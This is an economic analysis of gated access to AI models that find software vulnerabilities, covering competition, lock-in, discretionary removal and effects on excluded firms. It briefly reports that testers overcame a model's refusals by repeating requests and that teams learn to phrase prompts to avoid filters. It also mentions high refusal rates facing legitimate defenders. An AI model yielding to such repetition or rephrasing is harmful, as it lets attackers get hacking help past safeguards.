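Some researchers argue that customers never needed Mythos to find the flaws that made it famous. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test by AISLE, a security company that sells its own flaw-finding system. AISLE gave eight models the code containing the best-known flaw Mythos Preview found in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. A small open model also worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

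AISLE had already isolated the relevant code, which is a large part of the work. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. Two models always recognise the flaw, but the first wrongly flags 5% of sound functions and the second wrongly flags 0.1%. The first will raise about 500 false alarms and the second about 10. Both would get a perfect score on a test that showed them only the flawed function, but a small security team could work with only the second.

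AISLE's *System Over Model* responds to this objection with a simple system that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look. It repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw using equally small models. That flaw was already public, so AISLE knew what kind of bug it wanted to catch. The system also found new FreeBSD flaws, which the maintainers confirmed, and these are better evidence. In an independent test, *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran the system on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw on the first run, but a second run cast doubt on that result. A researcher writing for APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reproduced Mythos-type discoveries with commercial models and credited the software that organises the models' work.

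Mythos Preview did poorly on curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, finding one minor flaw and raising four false alarms. Several AI scanners had reportedly checked the code before, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than those scanners. By contrast, 21 notable organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average. Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing's usage credits probably also paid for much more searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on an equally large budget. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. The model's skill at writing exploits helps, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

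Some customers needed Mythos much more than others did. A software company that wants to clean up its own code has several alternatives, some of them very cheap, if it has people to set them up and check the results. A penetration-testing firm has to demonstrate that an attack works, and the downloadable models were far behind at that.

### Anthropic's forecast

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI reached that level before December. It is not yet clear whether many others will meet the forecast, partly because Anthropic gave no test for what counts as Mythos-class. By the easiest standard, finishing The Last Ones at least once, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had qualified by August.

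The measured lags allow a rough estimate of when downloadable models will match Mythos Preview. If these models stay 4 to 7 months behind the usual trend, and Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of it, they will match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its launch, between March and June 2027. If they reproduce sudden jumps as quickly as ordinary progress, they should have matched it by November 2026. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict which of these would happen. Anthropic's forecast fits the slower path well, but Epoch AI's October result does not rule out the faster one.

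### A price cut of two thirds

Anthropic cut its price by 68% in the seven months between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2, from $25 to $8 per million input tokens and from $125 to $40 per million output tokens. The model improved over the same period. A company whose customers had no alternative would have less reason to cut prices, so the cut suggests that Anthropic faces competition.

But monopolists also cut prices when their costs fall. How much they cut depends on how demand responds to price. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the monopolist's best price is halfway between its cost and the most that any buyer would pay:

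price = (highest amount any buyer would pay + cost) / 2

In one common textbook case, a monopolist passes on half of any fall in its costs. Anthropic's cost would then have had to fall by $34 to explain a $17 cut in the input price, which is impossible if it was making a profit at $25. In another common case, the monopolist charges a fixed multiple of its cost, and a 68% fall in costs would explain the whole cut. Nobody can tell from the price list how much competition mattered without knowing Anthropic's costs and how its customers respond to prices.

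The competition may also be for different customers. If Anthropic still charges the same price for Mythos and Fable, as it did in June, competition for ordinary programming and office work could make Mythos cheaper even if no other company offered a comparable hacking tool.

OpenAI's spending is more direct evidence of competition over security customers. In September the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for water utilities, community banks, local governments and others, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Even if OpenAI did this for its reputation or for the public good, the offer gives a small bank another supplier. But a firm that fails the vetting gains nothing from a subsidy or a lower price.

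### Good for choice, bad for protection

With a lag of six months, critics can call a particular capability indispensable, and defenders can promise protection from it, for only about that long. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use it without being monitored, and any remaining safeguards may not slow them down much. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

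A bank can stop depending on a single developer before most criminals get the same capability, because it can turn to a rival's gated model and they can't. OpenAI took at most a few months to match Mythos Preview, while open-weight models have taken at least six months to catch up, by Epoch AI's measure. A period when banks can choose between suppliers and most criminals still lack access is about the best result gating can produce, though a testing firm that every developer rejects doesn't benefit from it.

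### Rivals with the same rules

Test results show what developers have built, which is often more than they will sell to a given applicant. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the 41 V8 flaws that Kimi K3 had failed on, but it ran that test with Daybreak Blue access, which an ordinary customer doesn't have. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from all the leading models.

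A second gated supplier helps a rejected firm only if it judges applicants differently. Take again developers that each wrongly reject 20% of honest firms, but suppose that they look for similar credentials, so that each additional developer rejects 80% of the firms that all the earlier ones turned away:

| Developers | Rejected by all, independent decisions | Rejected by all, similar rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
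| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 12.8% |

If suppliers have similar rules, and each additional one rejects 80% of the firms already turned down, two more suppliers would accept only about a third of the firms that the first one rejected. The 80% is hypothetical, and the real rules differ in places. A solo consultant, for instance, can apply as an individual for OpenAI's higher tier but not for either of Anthropic's two tiers. Both companies will probably reject a firm that can't prove its identity or show what its security work consists of.

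### A new lead with each model

Anthropic launched versions of Mythos in April, June, September and November, so someone who relies on models six to seven months behind is two or three versions behind.

Counting in months can also hide how large the gap is. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At a steady pace:

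leading model's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If a model trails the leader by 6.5 months, the leader can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long. If the length of tasks that models can handle began doubling every three months and the lag stayed the same, that ratio would rise to 4.5. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's trend, though AISI couldn't yet tell whether they had started a faster one. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, two months after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

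Whether an alternative is good enough depends on whom the customer has to keep up with. A hospital facing criminals who use downloaded models may be safe enough with a tool as good as theirs and a few months' head start on fixing vulnerabilities. The same tool may not be enough against a foreign state with its own advanced models. A penetration-testing firm has to keep up with other testing firms, and if they have the latest version of Mythos, its clients will notice that it is using a model several months older.

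## Are admitted customers locked in?

A bank may find it too expensive to switch developers even when another one offers an equally good model. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces this switching cost to any investment that a buyer makes in its current seller and would have to repeat for a new one. A customer is locked in when its switching cost is high enough to keep it with the same seller even when the terms get worse.

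Much of what customers spend to enter a gated program doesn't lock them in. If a bank spends $200,000 on better login security to satisfy Anthropic, and OpenAI would accept the same system, the bank can switch without spending that money again. The expense may still discourage small firms from applying.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes learning costs from transactional switching costs. A buyer who has learned to use two sellers' products can switch between them freely, but a buyer who rents equipment has to return it and arrange a new rental with each switch. Sellers can also create switching costs by contract, as airlines do with frequent-flyer programs.

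### Cheap at first, expensive later

Lock-in doesn't necessarily make customers pay more overall, because sellers may compete harder to win them before they are locked in. Farrell and Klemperer show this with a two-period model. Suppose two developers have equally good models, either would spend $1 million a year to serve the bank, and switching between them would cost the bank $3 million. Neither developer can commit to next year's price.

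In the second year, the rival would serve the bank for $1 million, so the bank's current developer can charge almost $4 million before the bank leaves. Both developers foresee this, and in the first year they bid for the bank until the winner is paying it $2 million to sign up. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of serving the bank in each year and *s* is its switching cost:

- first-year price = *c*₁ − *s*
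- second-year price = *c*₂ + *s*
- total = *c*₁ + *c*₂

The bank pays $2 million over two years, exactly what the service costs. But Farrell and Klemperer warn that early competition often returns only part of the later profit to customers. They think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them, and that these costs make it harder for a newcomer to win many existing customers at once.

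The gated programs fit some of the model's assumptions. Standard contracts don't fix prices for long. Anthropic can change its published rates on 30 days' notice under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, and OpenAI can do so on 14 days' notice under the May 2025 version of its services agreement. The $100 million in credits that Anthropic promised Glasswing's members also resembles a first-year discount. However, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it chose those members, so it had less need to bid for them than the developers in the model do.

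Anthropic has since cut its prices, after early members had had months to build their work around Mythos, whereas the model predicts a rise. The cut is evidence that Anthropic has not exploited these customers so far, but they could still be locked in. A developer that publishes a single price can't raise it for existing customers without putting off new ones, who may be worth more while the market is growing quickly.

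### What a customer would have to do again

The need for a new approval is the clearest barrier to switching developers. Each developer runs its own checks, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules give credit for an approval by the other. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that a customer received in September, limits the approval to one account number and the uses described in the application, so it doesn't carry over even to the customer's other Anthropic accounts. OpenAI lets one approval cover both its programming interface and ChatGPT, but requires another for GPT-6 Cyber.

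In Farrell and Klemperer's terms, approval works like a learning cost, because once both developers have approved the bank, it can divide its work between them as it likes for as long as both approvals last. A bank that moves by choice can also keep using its old model while it waits for the new approval, so a slow review does it little harm. The greater risk is that the second developer will refuse. A customer willing to spend enough can overcome most switching costs, but not a refusal. Each developer's strictness therefore helps keep the other's customers in place, whether or not anyone intends it.

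Customers can reuse most of the security changes they make to qualify. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even for Defense Access and will stop accepting long-lived access keys. It recommends a system that issues short-lived credentials to a company's software instead. A bank that adopts these measures will be safer with any supplier. A few requirements are specific to one developer, but they are small jobs for a large security team. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from approved internet addresses, and customers that don't let OpenAI store their requests have to set up a separate safety-processing system.

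Workflows are probably the largest obstacle to switching for most customers, and the hardest to measure. A team that works with one model for months learns which of its alarms to trust, how to phrase requests so that the filters don't block them, and how to feed its findings into the team's other tools. OpenAI sells a Daybreak plugin that scans code continuously, investigates findings across a customer's security products and prepares patches. A bank that switched to another developer's tool would have to rebuild the connection to each product it had linked to the plugin.

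This effect can be strong. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of US government agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. The study found that agencies tended to buy again from the same maker, even after controlling for other reasons to prefer it. But people instruct AI models largely in ordinary language, so a team should be able to move more of its work to a rival's model than a mainframe customer could. Under both companies' standard agreements, customers also own the models' output, so a bank that leaves can take its reports, exploits and patches with it.

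Developers also keep forcing customers to redo some of this work by retiring models. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, less than a year after releasing it, and has told customers to migrate to a newer model. Suppose that adapting to OpenAI's next model costs the bank $1 million and adapting to Anthropic's costs $3 million. When OpenAI retires the old model, leaving costs the bank only $2 million more than staying, instead of the full $3 million. Frequent retirements therefore give customers regular chances to leave at a reduced cost.

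A customer with a large balance of credits has a reason to stay until it has spent them, because OpenAI's *Service credit terms* prohibit transfers and let the company cancel a balance when it suspends or ends a customer's use of its services. A minimum spending commitment can bind a customer more tightly. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer normally can't cancel one, and if the agreement ends early, the unpaid remainder usually falls due at once. Anthropic's standard terms let a business customer leave at any time by giving notice, though large customers may negotiate different terms.

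Stored data adds very little lock-in. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company normally deletes requests and answers from Mythos-class models after 30 days, unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Once they are deleted, the customer has nothing to retrieve, whereas with many business products, records build up on the supplier's servers until moving them is a major project.

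Data retention still burdens customers while they stay. Anthropic requires it by default for everyone in its cyber program and uses the stored data to detect attacks that are visible only across many requests. In April, its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. By October, an organisation with such an exemption could join and keep it for work on its own systems. Joining OpenAI's Daybreak neither grants an exemption from storage nor cancels one that a customer already has.

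### Several clouds and two suppliers

Customers can buy gated models through cloud providers instead of directly from the developer. Anthropic sells all three tiers of its cyber program through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, although on Bedrock, one of Amazon's AI services, it currently admits only customers with an exemption from data storage. OpenAI also offers Daybreak through Bedrock. A bank that already runs its systems on Amazon's cloud can try both companies' models without changing cloud providers, which removes some of the technical work of switching.

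Being able to choose among clouds makes customers less dependent on any one cloud company, but hardly less dependent on the developer, which still decides who gets in. Anthropic makes cloud customers apply through its own portal, and OpenAI requires its standard approval for Daybreak on Bedrock. If Anthropic withdraws a bank's approval, the bank can't get it back by moving from Amazon to Google.

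Some of the evidence customers gather for one application will help with the next. For its Red Team tier, Anthropic accepts an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, both common results of outside security audits, as part of the proof from a company's internal testing team. Independent bodies issue these documents, as well as the CREST accreditation for testing firms, so they are valid with any supplier. OpenAI doesn't publish a comparable list, but it asks applicants about their security capabilities, so a recognised certificate would presumably help there too.

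Cisco and CrowdStrike had joined both developers' programs by April. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* also listed them among Daybreak's partners in August, when OpenAI was expanding the program. Both companies have already completed the most unpredictable part of switching, getting a second developer to admit them. But developers want them as partners, so their success is weak evidence about whether a regional bank could do the same. Membership in both programs also doesn't show whether either developer's model could do the other's work.

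Researchers could better judge whether customers are locked in by asking security teams how many approvals they hold and how much work they have moved between developers in the past year. General surveys of how many AI suppliers businesses use would not settle the question, because a company might pay both developers for ordinary programming help but have only one developer's approval for gated work.

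Customers who stay aren't necessarily locked in. Farrell and Klemperer mention a study that used households' breakfast cereal purchases to infer an average switching cost of $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Changing cereal doesn't require rebuilding anything, so customers can be loyal for other reasons, including habit.

### Access at the developer's discretion

A customer can also lose access to a model that it wants to keep. This risk is different from lock-in, where a customer can't practically leave. The published terms are much better evidence that customers could lose access than that they are locked in.

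OpenAI's terms give it the most freedom. The Albanian version of its application form for organisations, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, contains the English text of the program's participant addendum as of August 2026. The addendum lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services "or its business". OpenAI can end a customer's access without a refund, or make continued access depend on new requirements. It has since renamed the English form *Request Daybreak Access* and may also have revised the legal terms. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, contain no clause about Daybreak.

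Each company reserves more freedom for its gated program than for its ordinary services:

| Terms | When the developer may suspend access | Notice of suspension | Limit on the customer's liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, standard business terms | Security risk, breach of the terms, legal bar or a large rise in its costs | Reasonable efforts | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, cyber program | It sees activity that violates its policies | None promised | No separate rule published |
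| OpenAI, services agreement (May 2025) | Legal requirement, breach of the terms or a security emergency | Reasonable efforts, unless urgent | 12 months' payments, with exceptions |
| OpenAI, cyber addendum (August 2026) | It considers this necessary for its services or business | None promised | None |

Anthropic's program rules are narrower than OpenAI's because Anthropic must see a violation before it withdraws access, although it alone decides what counts as one. Its standard terms require 30 days' notice if it ends a contract without cause, but this probably doesn't protect a place in the cyber program, because a bank that loses Mythos can still use the general-release models and so its contract continues. A customer can also lose access through a clerical mistake. If a company on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its tier's limit on users, which counts every administrator, all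 its workspaces lose gated access until it is back under the limit.

The liability terms are one-sided. Suppose a bank pays OpenAI $500,000 a year. Under the 2025 agreement, neither side would normally owe the other more than that amount. The addendum removes the limit for the bank but not for OpenAI, so the bank could face an unlimited claim for breaking the addendum, for example by failing to report that its application is out of date. The bank must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over a prohibited use of the bank's approved logins, though the 2025 agreement had already exempted such payments from the limit. A developer has good reason to make customers careful with a hacking tool, but that doesn't explain why its own liability should stay capped if it wrongly cuts off a careful customer.

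Neither company promises advance notice of removal, a full explanation or an appeal. Their existing procedures mostly deal with smaller problems. Anthropic's approval email links to a form where customers can object if its filters block an individual request by mistake. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but it doesn't promise to explain what was wrong with their application. When OpenAI removes individual users, its notice may identify an account requirement that they no longer meet. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

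Business customers can take a dispute to arbitration under either company's standard agreement, but they would struggle to recover what removal cost them because both agreements generally exclude lost profits. Anthropic's terms also rule out claims for the cost of finding a substitute, so a bank that Anthropic wrongly expelled would normally have to pay its own switching costs.

OpenAI has already removed customers because of its own error. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts. The company apologised and accepted responsibility, but it told these users to apply again under the current requirements and didn't guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI may have been right to recheck people it had not verified properly, but they still faced a delay and the risk of refusal.

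An earlier case involved Anthropic's ordinary service. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reported that a company with more than 60 accounts lost access in April 2026 without explanation and could appeal only through a web form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, which had apparently been suspended because of a false alarm. In gated programs, developers have more to watch for and wider powers to act, so similar mistakes are at least as likely, even if closer vetting prevents some.

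### What being cut off would cost

Expulsion makes waiting for a new approval much more expensive, because the customer can't use its old model in the meantime. The hypothetical bank from earlier expects to lose $40 million a year to security breaches with no such model and $25 million with a rival's, so each week of waiting costs it about $290,000. If the review and technical work take six weeks, the total is about $1.7 million. A developer that learns why the bank lost its previous access may also take longer to decide, or may refuse.

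The bank can avoid most of this loss by getting the second approval in advance and keeping the connection ready. If it thinks it has a 2% chance of expulsion in any year, this precaution is worth about $35,000 a year, which a bank can afford. Having two working suppliers also makes the bank less locked in. Customers therefore have a reason to avoid depending on a developer that is free to remove them.

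Customers that can't arrange a second supplier are in a weaker position. A six-person testing firm may not have time to maintain two sets of tools, or the second developer may have refused it. If Anthropic then imposes a new condition, the firm has to weigh complying against losing the model altogether. This could happen even if the firm had built nothing around Mythos and owed Anthropic nothing.

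## Do admitted organisations gain at the expense of those left out?

A customer can depend heavily on its developer and still have an advantage over everyone the developer turned away. How much outsiders lose depends on what the customer does with the model. The customer can use it to make its own products safer, improve the security services it sells, or find flaws in other people's software before they do.

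| Benefit to the admitted customer | Outsiders who share in it | Outsiders who don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safer products and systems of its own | Users of its products, once they install the repairs | Rivals, and anyone who doesn't use its products |
| Better security services to sell | Clients who pay for them | Competing security firms |
| Knowledge of flaws in other people's software | Everyone who uses the software, after its makers repair it | Everyone, until then |

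An outsider can also fall behind even if its own product gets no worse. If Google uses Mythos to fix security flaws in its browser and a smaller browser company can't, the smaller company's browser is as safe as it was in March, but customers have a new reason to choose Google's.

### Repairs to members' own products

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is free and normally updates itself, so a testing firm that had no access to Mythos received these fixes along with everyone else.

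The figure comes from Anthropic's May 22 update on Project Glasswing, which also reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (high or critical severity) within a month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 400 serious flaws and 1,600 lesser ones in its most important systems. Its customers benefit from the repairs without doing anything. Other uses help few people outside the admitted organisation. At one partner bank, Mythos helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which is of no use to other banks.

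Anthropic's numbers don't show how many of these flaws the partners would have found anyway. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, provides the best independent test. Mosk counts the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in the products of 13 admitted firms (the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May), and estimates how much more they increased after admission than those of firms without access. The estimates are differences in logarithms, which convert to percentages like this:

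- compared with 267 Chinese firms: *e*^0.784 − 1 ≈ 120% more disclosures
- compared with 26 large firms outside China: *e*^0.339 − 1 ≈ 40% more disclosures

The Chinese firms are the main comparison because Anthropic barred them throughout. An admitted firm had previously disclosed an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month, and that number rose by about 36 relative to the Chinese firms. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even faster, to about two and a half times the expected number, so the admitted firms weren't just publishing trivial bugs.

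But Huawei was never going to get Mythos, and complaints about unfair competition usually come from firms that might have got access. The 26 large firms, which include security vendors, chipmakers and banks, are closer to that description. The estimated advantage over them is 40%, but this estimate is statistically weaker than the one for the Chinese firms. It covers only April and May, because some of the 26 may have joined in June, and the lead over the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. Some of the 26 may also have been among the more than 40 organisations that Anthropic admitted in April without naming them, in which case the true advantage would be larger than 40%.

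More disclosures don't necessarily mean fewer break-ins. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the admitted firms' published flaws, but mainly because those firms published more of them. The number exploited didn't change relative to the 26 large firms. If many attackers had turned to excluded companies as easier targets, as Singh worried they would, that number should have fallen at the admitted firms compared with the others. But only about 6.5 flaws a month were exploited across all 13 firms, so a moderate shift could have gone unnoticed.

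Independent bug hunters, many of whom earn bounties by reporting flaws to large software companies, have a more concrete grievance. None of them had Mythos in the spring. At the average admitted firm, the number of published flaws found by its own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch than the comparison predicts, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China.

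So the firms without Mythos got some extra scrutiny from researchers it had displaced. The shift was small in absolute terms. Researchers who had worked mostly on the admitted firms' code found about one fewer flaw in it every two years. Part of the shift may have begun before the launch. Mosk didn't measure the researchers' earnings, so they may have kept busy but earned less.

### Flaws in shared software

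Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, separate from the partners' 10,000, and had rated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were of high or critical severity.

The software's maintainers rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws assessed by both as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also questioned the accuracy figures because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings (245) than the public record listed as fixed (202). The number of withdrawals is weaker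 evidence than the gap in ratings, because an entry can count as withdrawn when someone has only edited its details and created a new one (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

Outsiders benefit only from flaws that somebody repairs. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks how many findings have got that far, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, preserved the counts for May:

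| | May 22 | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include findings by other Claude models. The share of reported flaws that have been patched has doubled, but the number without a known patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers patched roughly 100 a month over that period. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more.

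That is too pessimistic in some respects. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist, and some real flaws aren't worth fixing. But in May Anthropic could also point out that most reports were less than 90 days old, and their age no longer explains the older part of the backlog. Anthropic said then that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws still unpatched.

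A member that finds a flaw in an open-source library can repair its own copy the same day or switch off the affected feature. A hospital whose scheduling software includes the same library has to wait for the maintainers to write a patch, for the software's maker to include it in an update, and for its own staff to install that update. With 12% of reported flaws patched, a hospital that installed half of the available patches within a month would be protected from about 6 in every 100 reported flaws.

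A patch can even make a hospital that is slow to install it less safe for a while, because attackers can study the patch to learn what it fixes. The delay before the patch exists seems to be the larger problem. Linux distributions, which package open-source programs for users, had no access to Mythos, but Mosk found that they typically shipped patches for the admitted firms' published flaws within a day.

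Anthropic itself holds much of the unshared knowledge. By November, outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not reported many genuine flaws because it lacks the capacity. Delayed reporting causes problems even if nobody misuses the flaws. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic told them.

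The search also creates work for people who never asked to join. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether a closed program reduces the total amount of security work, moves it onto maintainers, or builds up a private backlog. The dashboard now provides partial evidence of all three for the open-source scan, but there is no such record for the partners' 10,000 flaws. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the details. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra public disclosures a month from all 13 firms combined, so either most of the partners' findings remain unfixed or the partners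 repaired them in private systems where no public notice is needed.

### Who got in, and when

Anthropic started with large American companies. All 12 launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and ABI Research, a market research firm, noted that the EU had largely been left out. For the first eight weeks, a European power company or an American water utility had little chance of admission, even if it badly needed to find flaws in its systems.

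The June expansion was much more international, but Anthropic didn't publish the new members' names, so they can be identified only through announcements and news reports. Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026) described the telecoms company BT as the first British member to confirm joining. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Fifth Third Bancorp, a regional American bank, had been invited, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported a few unnamed Indian members. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cited sources who said the new group included the cloud security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik.

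SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that two public bodies, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Neither competes with private security firms, and an agency like ENISA can pass warnings to organisations without access, so admitting them probably helped outsiders more than admitting another bank would have.

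The June group was more varied by sector and country than by size, because Anthropic still chose members by how many people an attack on them could harm. BT's customers get a safer network, but Fifth Third's smaller competitors don't benefit from its internal repairs, and they couldn't see from any published list which rivals had Mythos.

The length of the head start depended on the use. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have Mythos scan their own code from August 21, four and a half months after the launch. Security teams that wanted to work with the model directly had to wait six months, until the three-tier program opened on October 6. Some partners had also been using Mythos for several weeks before the launch. Firms controlled from China or Russia remained ineligible.

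### Help for those outside

Anthropic has offered outsiders three main kinds of help: $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, a $35 million fund of Claude credits, and scans it sells through Claude Security. The donations are small next to the $100 million in credits it set aside for Glasswing's participants. They would come to less than $800 for each of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November, though the money went to organisations and not directly to the maintainers who have to write the patches.

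The $35 million fund addresses the right problem, since its priorities include patching known flaws in widely used projects and automating that work so that other projects can copy it. But the credits pay for use of a model, while maintainers mostly lack time. Claude can draft a patch, but someone who knows the software still has to check that it doesn't break anything. Anthropic also began with a few large grants, so most projects will benefit only if the first recipients develop methods that others can use. A separate partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, is meant to help maintainers sort through the reports they receive.

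Claude Security, the code-scanning service that Anthropic moved to Mythos in August, does more for a software company that missed the first rounds. Anthropic charges only for the tokens used. Customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with the tool in its first three weeks, when it still ran on the public Claude Opus 4.7. By November, open-source maintainers had patched fewer than a third as many of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says this is because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually need volunteers and a careful disclosure process.

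A hospital gains much less, because it mostly runs software that other companies own, and Claude Security scans only the customer's own code. Anthropic won't search that software uninvited either. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source code, and closed code only where Anthropic has authorisation. If the maker of a hospital's scheduling system has no access to a strong model and doesn't buy a scan, the hospital can't scan the system on the maker's behalf. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that AI helps the defenders who can get the best systems, afford them and operate them. Admitting more organisations removes only the barrier to getting them.

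### Security firms in the middle

An organisation that can't operate Mythos itself can hire someone who does, or wait for the products that security companies are building on it. This could spread the benefit far beyond the admitted group, but a hospital that relied on such a product would depend on two companies. The security company sets the price, chooses its clients, and decides which of its other products the hospital must also buy. Anthropic decides whether the security company may offer the product.

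Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of offer:

| Offer | What the client gets | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managed service | Finished work, done with Claude by the security firm's staff and reviewed by them | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Results from a defensive tool that the client uses, without being able to direct the model or see its raw output | Open to applications, for Defense Access |
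| Unconstrained product | Any other tool, such as one that lets the client prompt the model | Not yet available |

A firm with five tools has to apply five times. Each application must explain who uses the tool and how, and name a company officer who signs off on it. For a constrained product, the firm also has to let Anthropic store the data. These rules keep unvetted people from using Mythos. They also give Anthropic a say over which new security products reach the market, including products that might compete with Claude Security.

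The rules restrain the largest testing companies too. Constrained products cover only defensive work, so a company that uses Mythos to break into clients' systems must have its own staff do the work. The cap of 75 approved users for Red Team Access limits how many clients even a large company can serve this way. In practice, the cap doesn't affect a six-person firm that gains access, and such a firm may be at less of a disadvantage than it feared.

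OpenAI handles client work differently. Its August participant addendum, printed in *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber* (the Malay version of its application form), limits use to a customer's own personnel and forbids customers to share or sell access to third parties without OpenAI's written consent. OpenAI's terms for government work rule out resale and customer-facing products altogether. But its help page lets customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, so a testing firm can apparently work for a hospital without a second application, as long as the firm's own staff run the model.

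A ban on resale has a good safety rationale, since a reseller could give the tool to someone the developer had rejected. But it also stops a rejected firm from buying access through an admitted one, so the firm can only buy finished work, quite possibly from a competitor. The power this gives admitted security firms depends on how many there are. A hospital can shop around if Anthropic approves dozens of similar products, but if it approves only two, their sellers can charge high prices for work that relies on a model neither of them built.

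Forrester's *Project Glasswing: The 10 Consequences Nobody's Writing About Yet* describes Anthropic as a core dependency for many security vendors, at least until the next capable model arrives. Forrester also expects testing firms to lose revenue if they keep charging as though finding flaws were the valuable part of the job. That would hurt both admitted and excluded firms, though an admitted firm can use the model to cut its costs.

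### Did admitted firms win customers?

There is no good evidence that admitted firms took customers from excluded ones because of their access. Mosk's study comes closest to testing this, but it measures disclosed flaws, not sales, prices or contracts.

CrowdStrike comes closest to being an example. In its results for the quarter that ended in April, it advertised itself as the only cybersecurity company that was a launch partner in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs. The claim may depend on a narrow definition of "launch partner", since Palo Alto Networks was also an early participant in both, but CrowdStrike evidently thinks admission impresses investors and clients.

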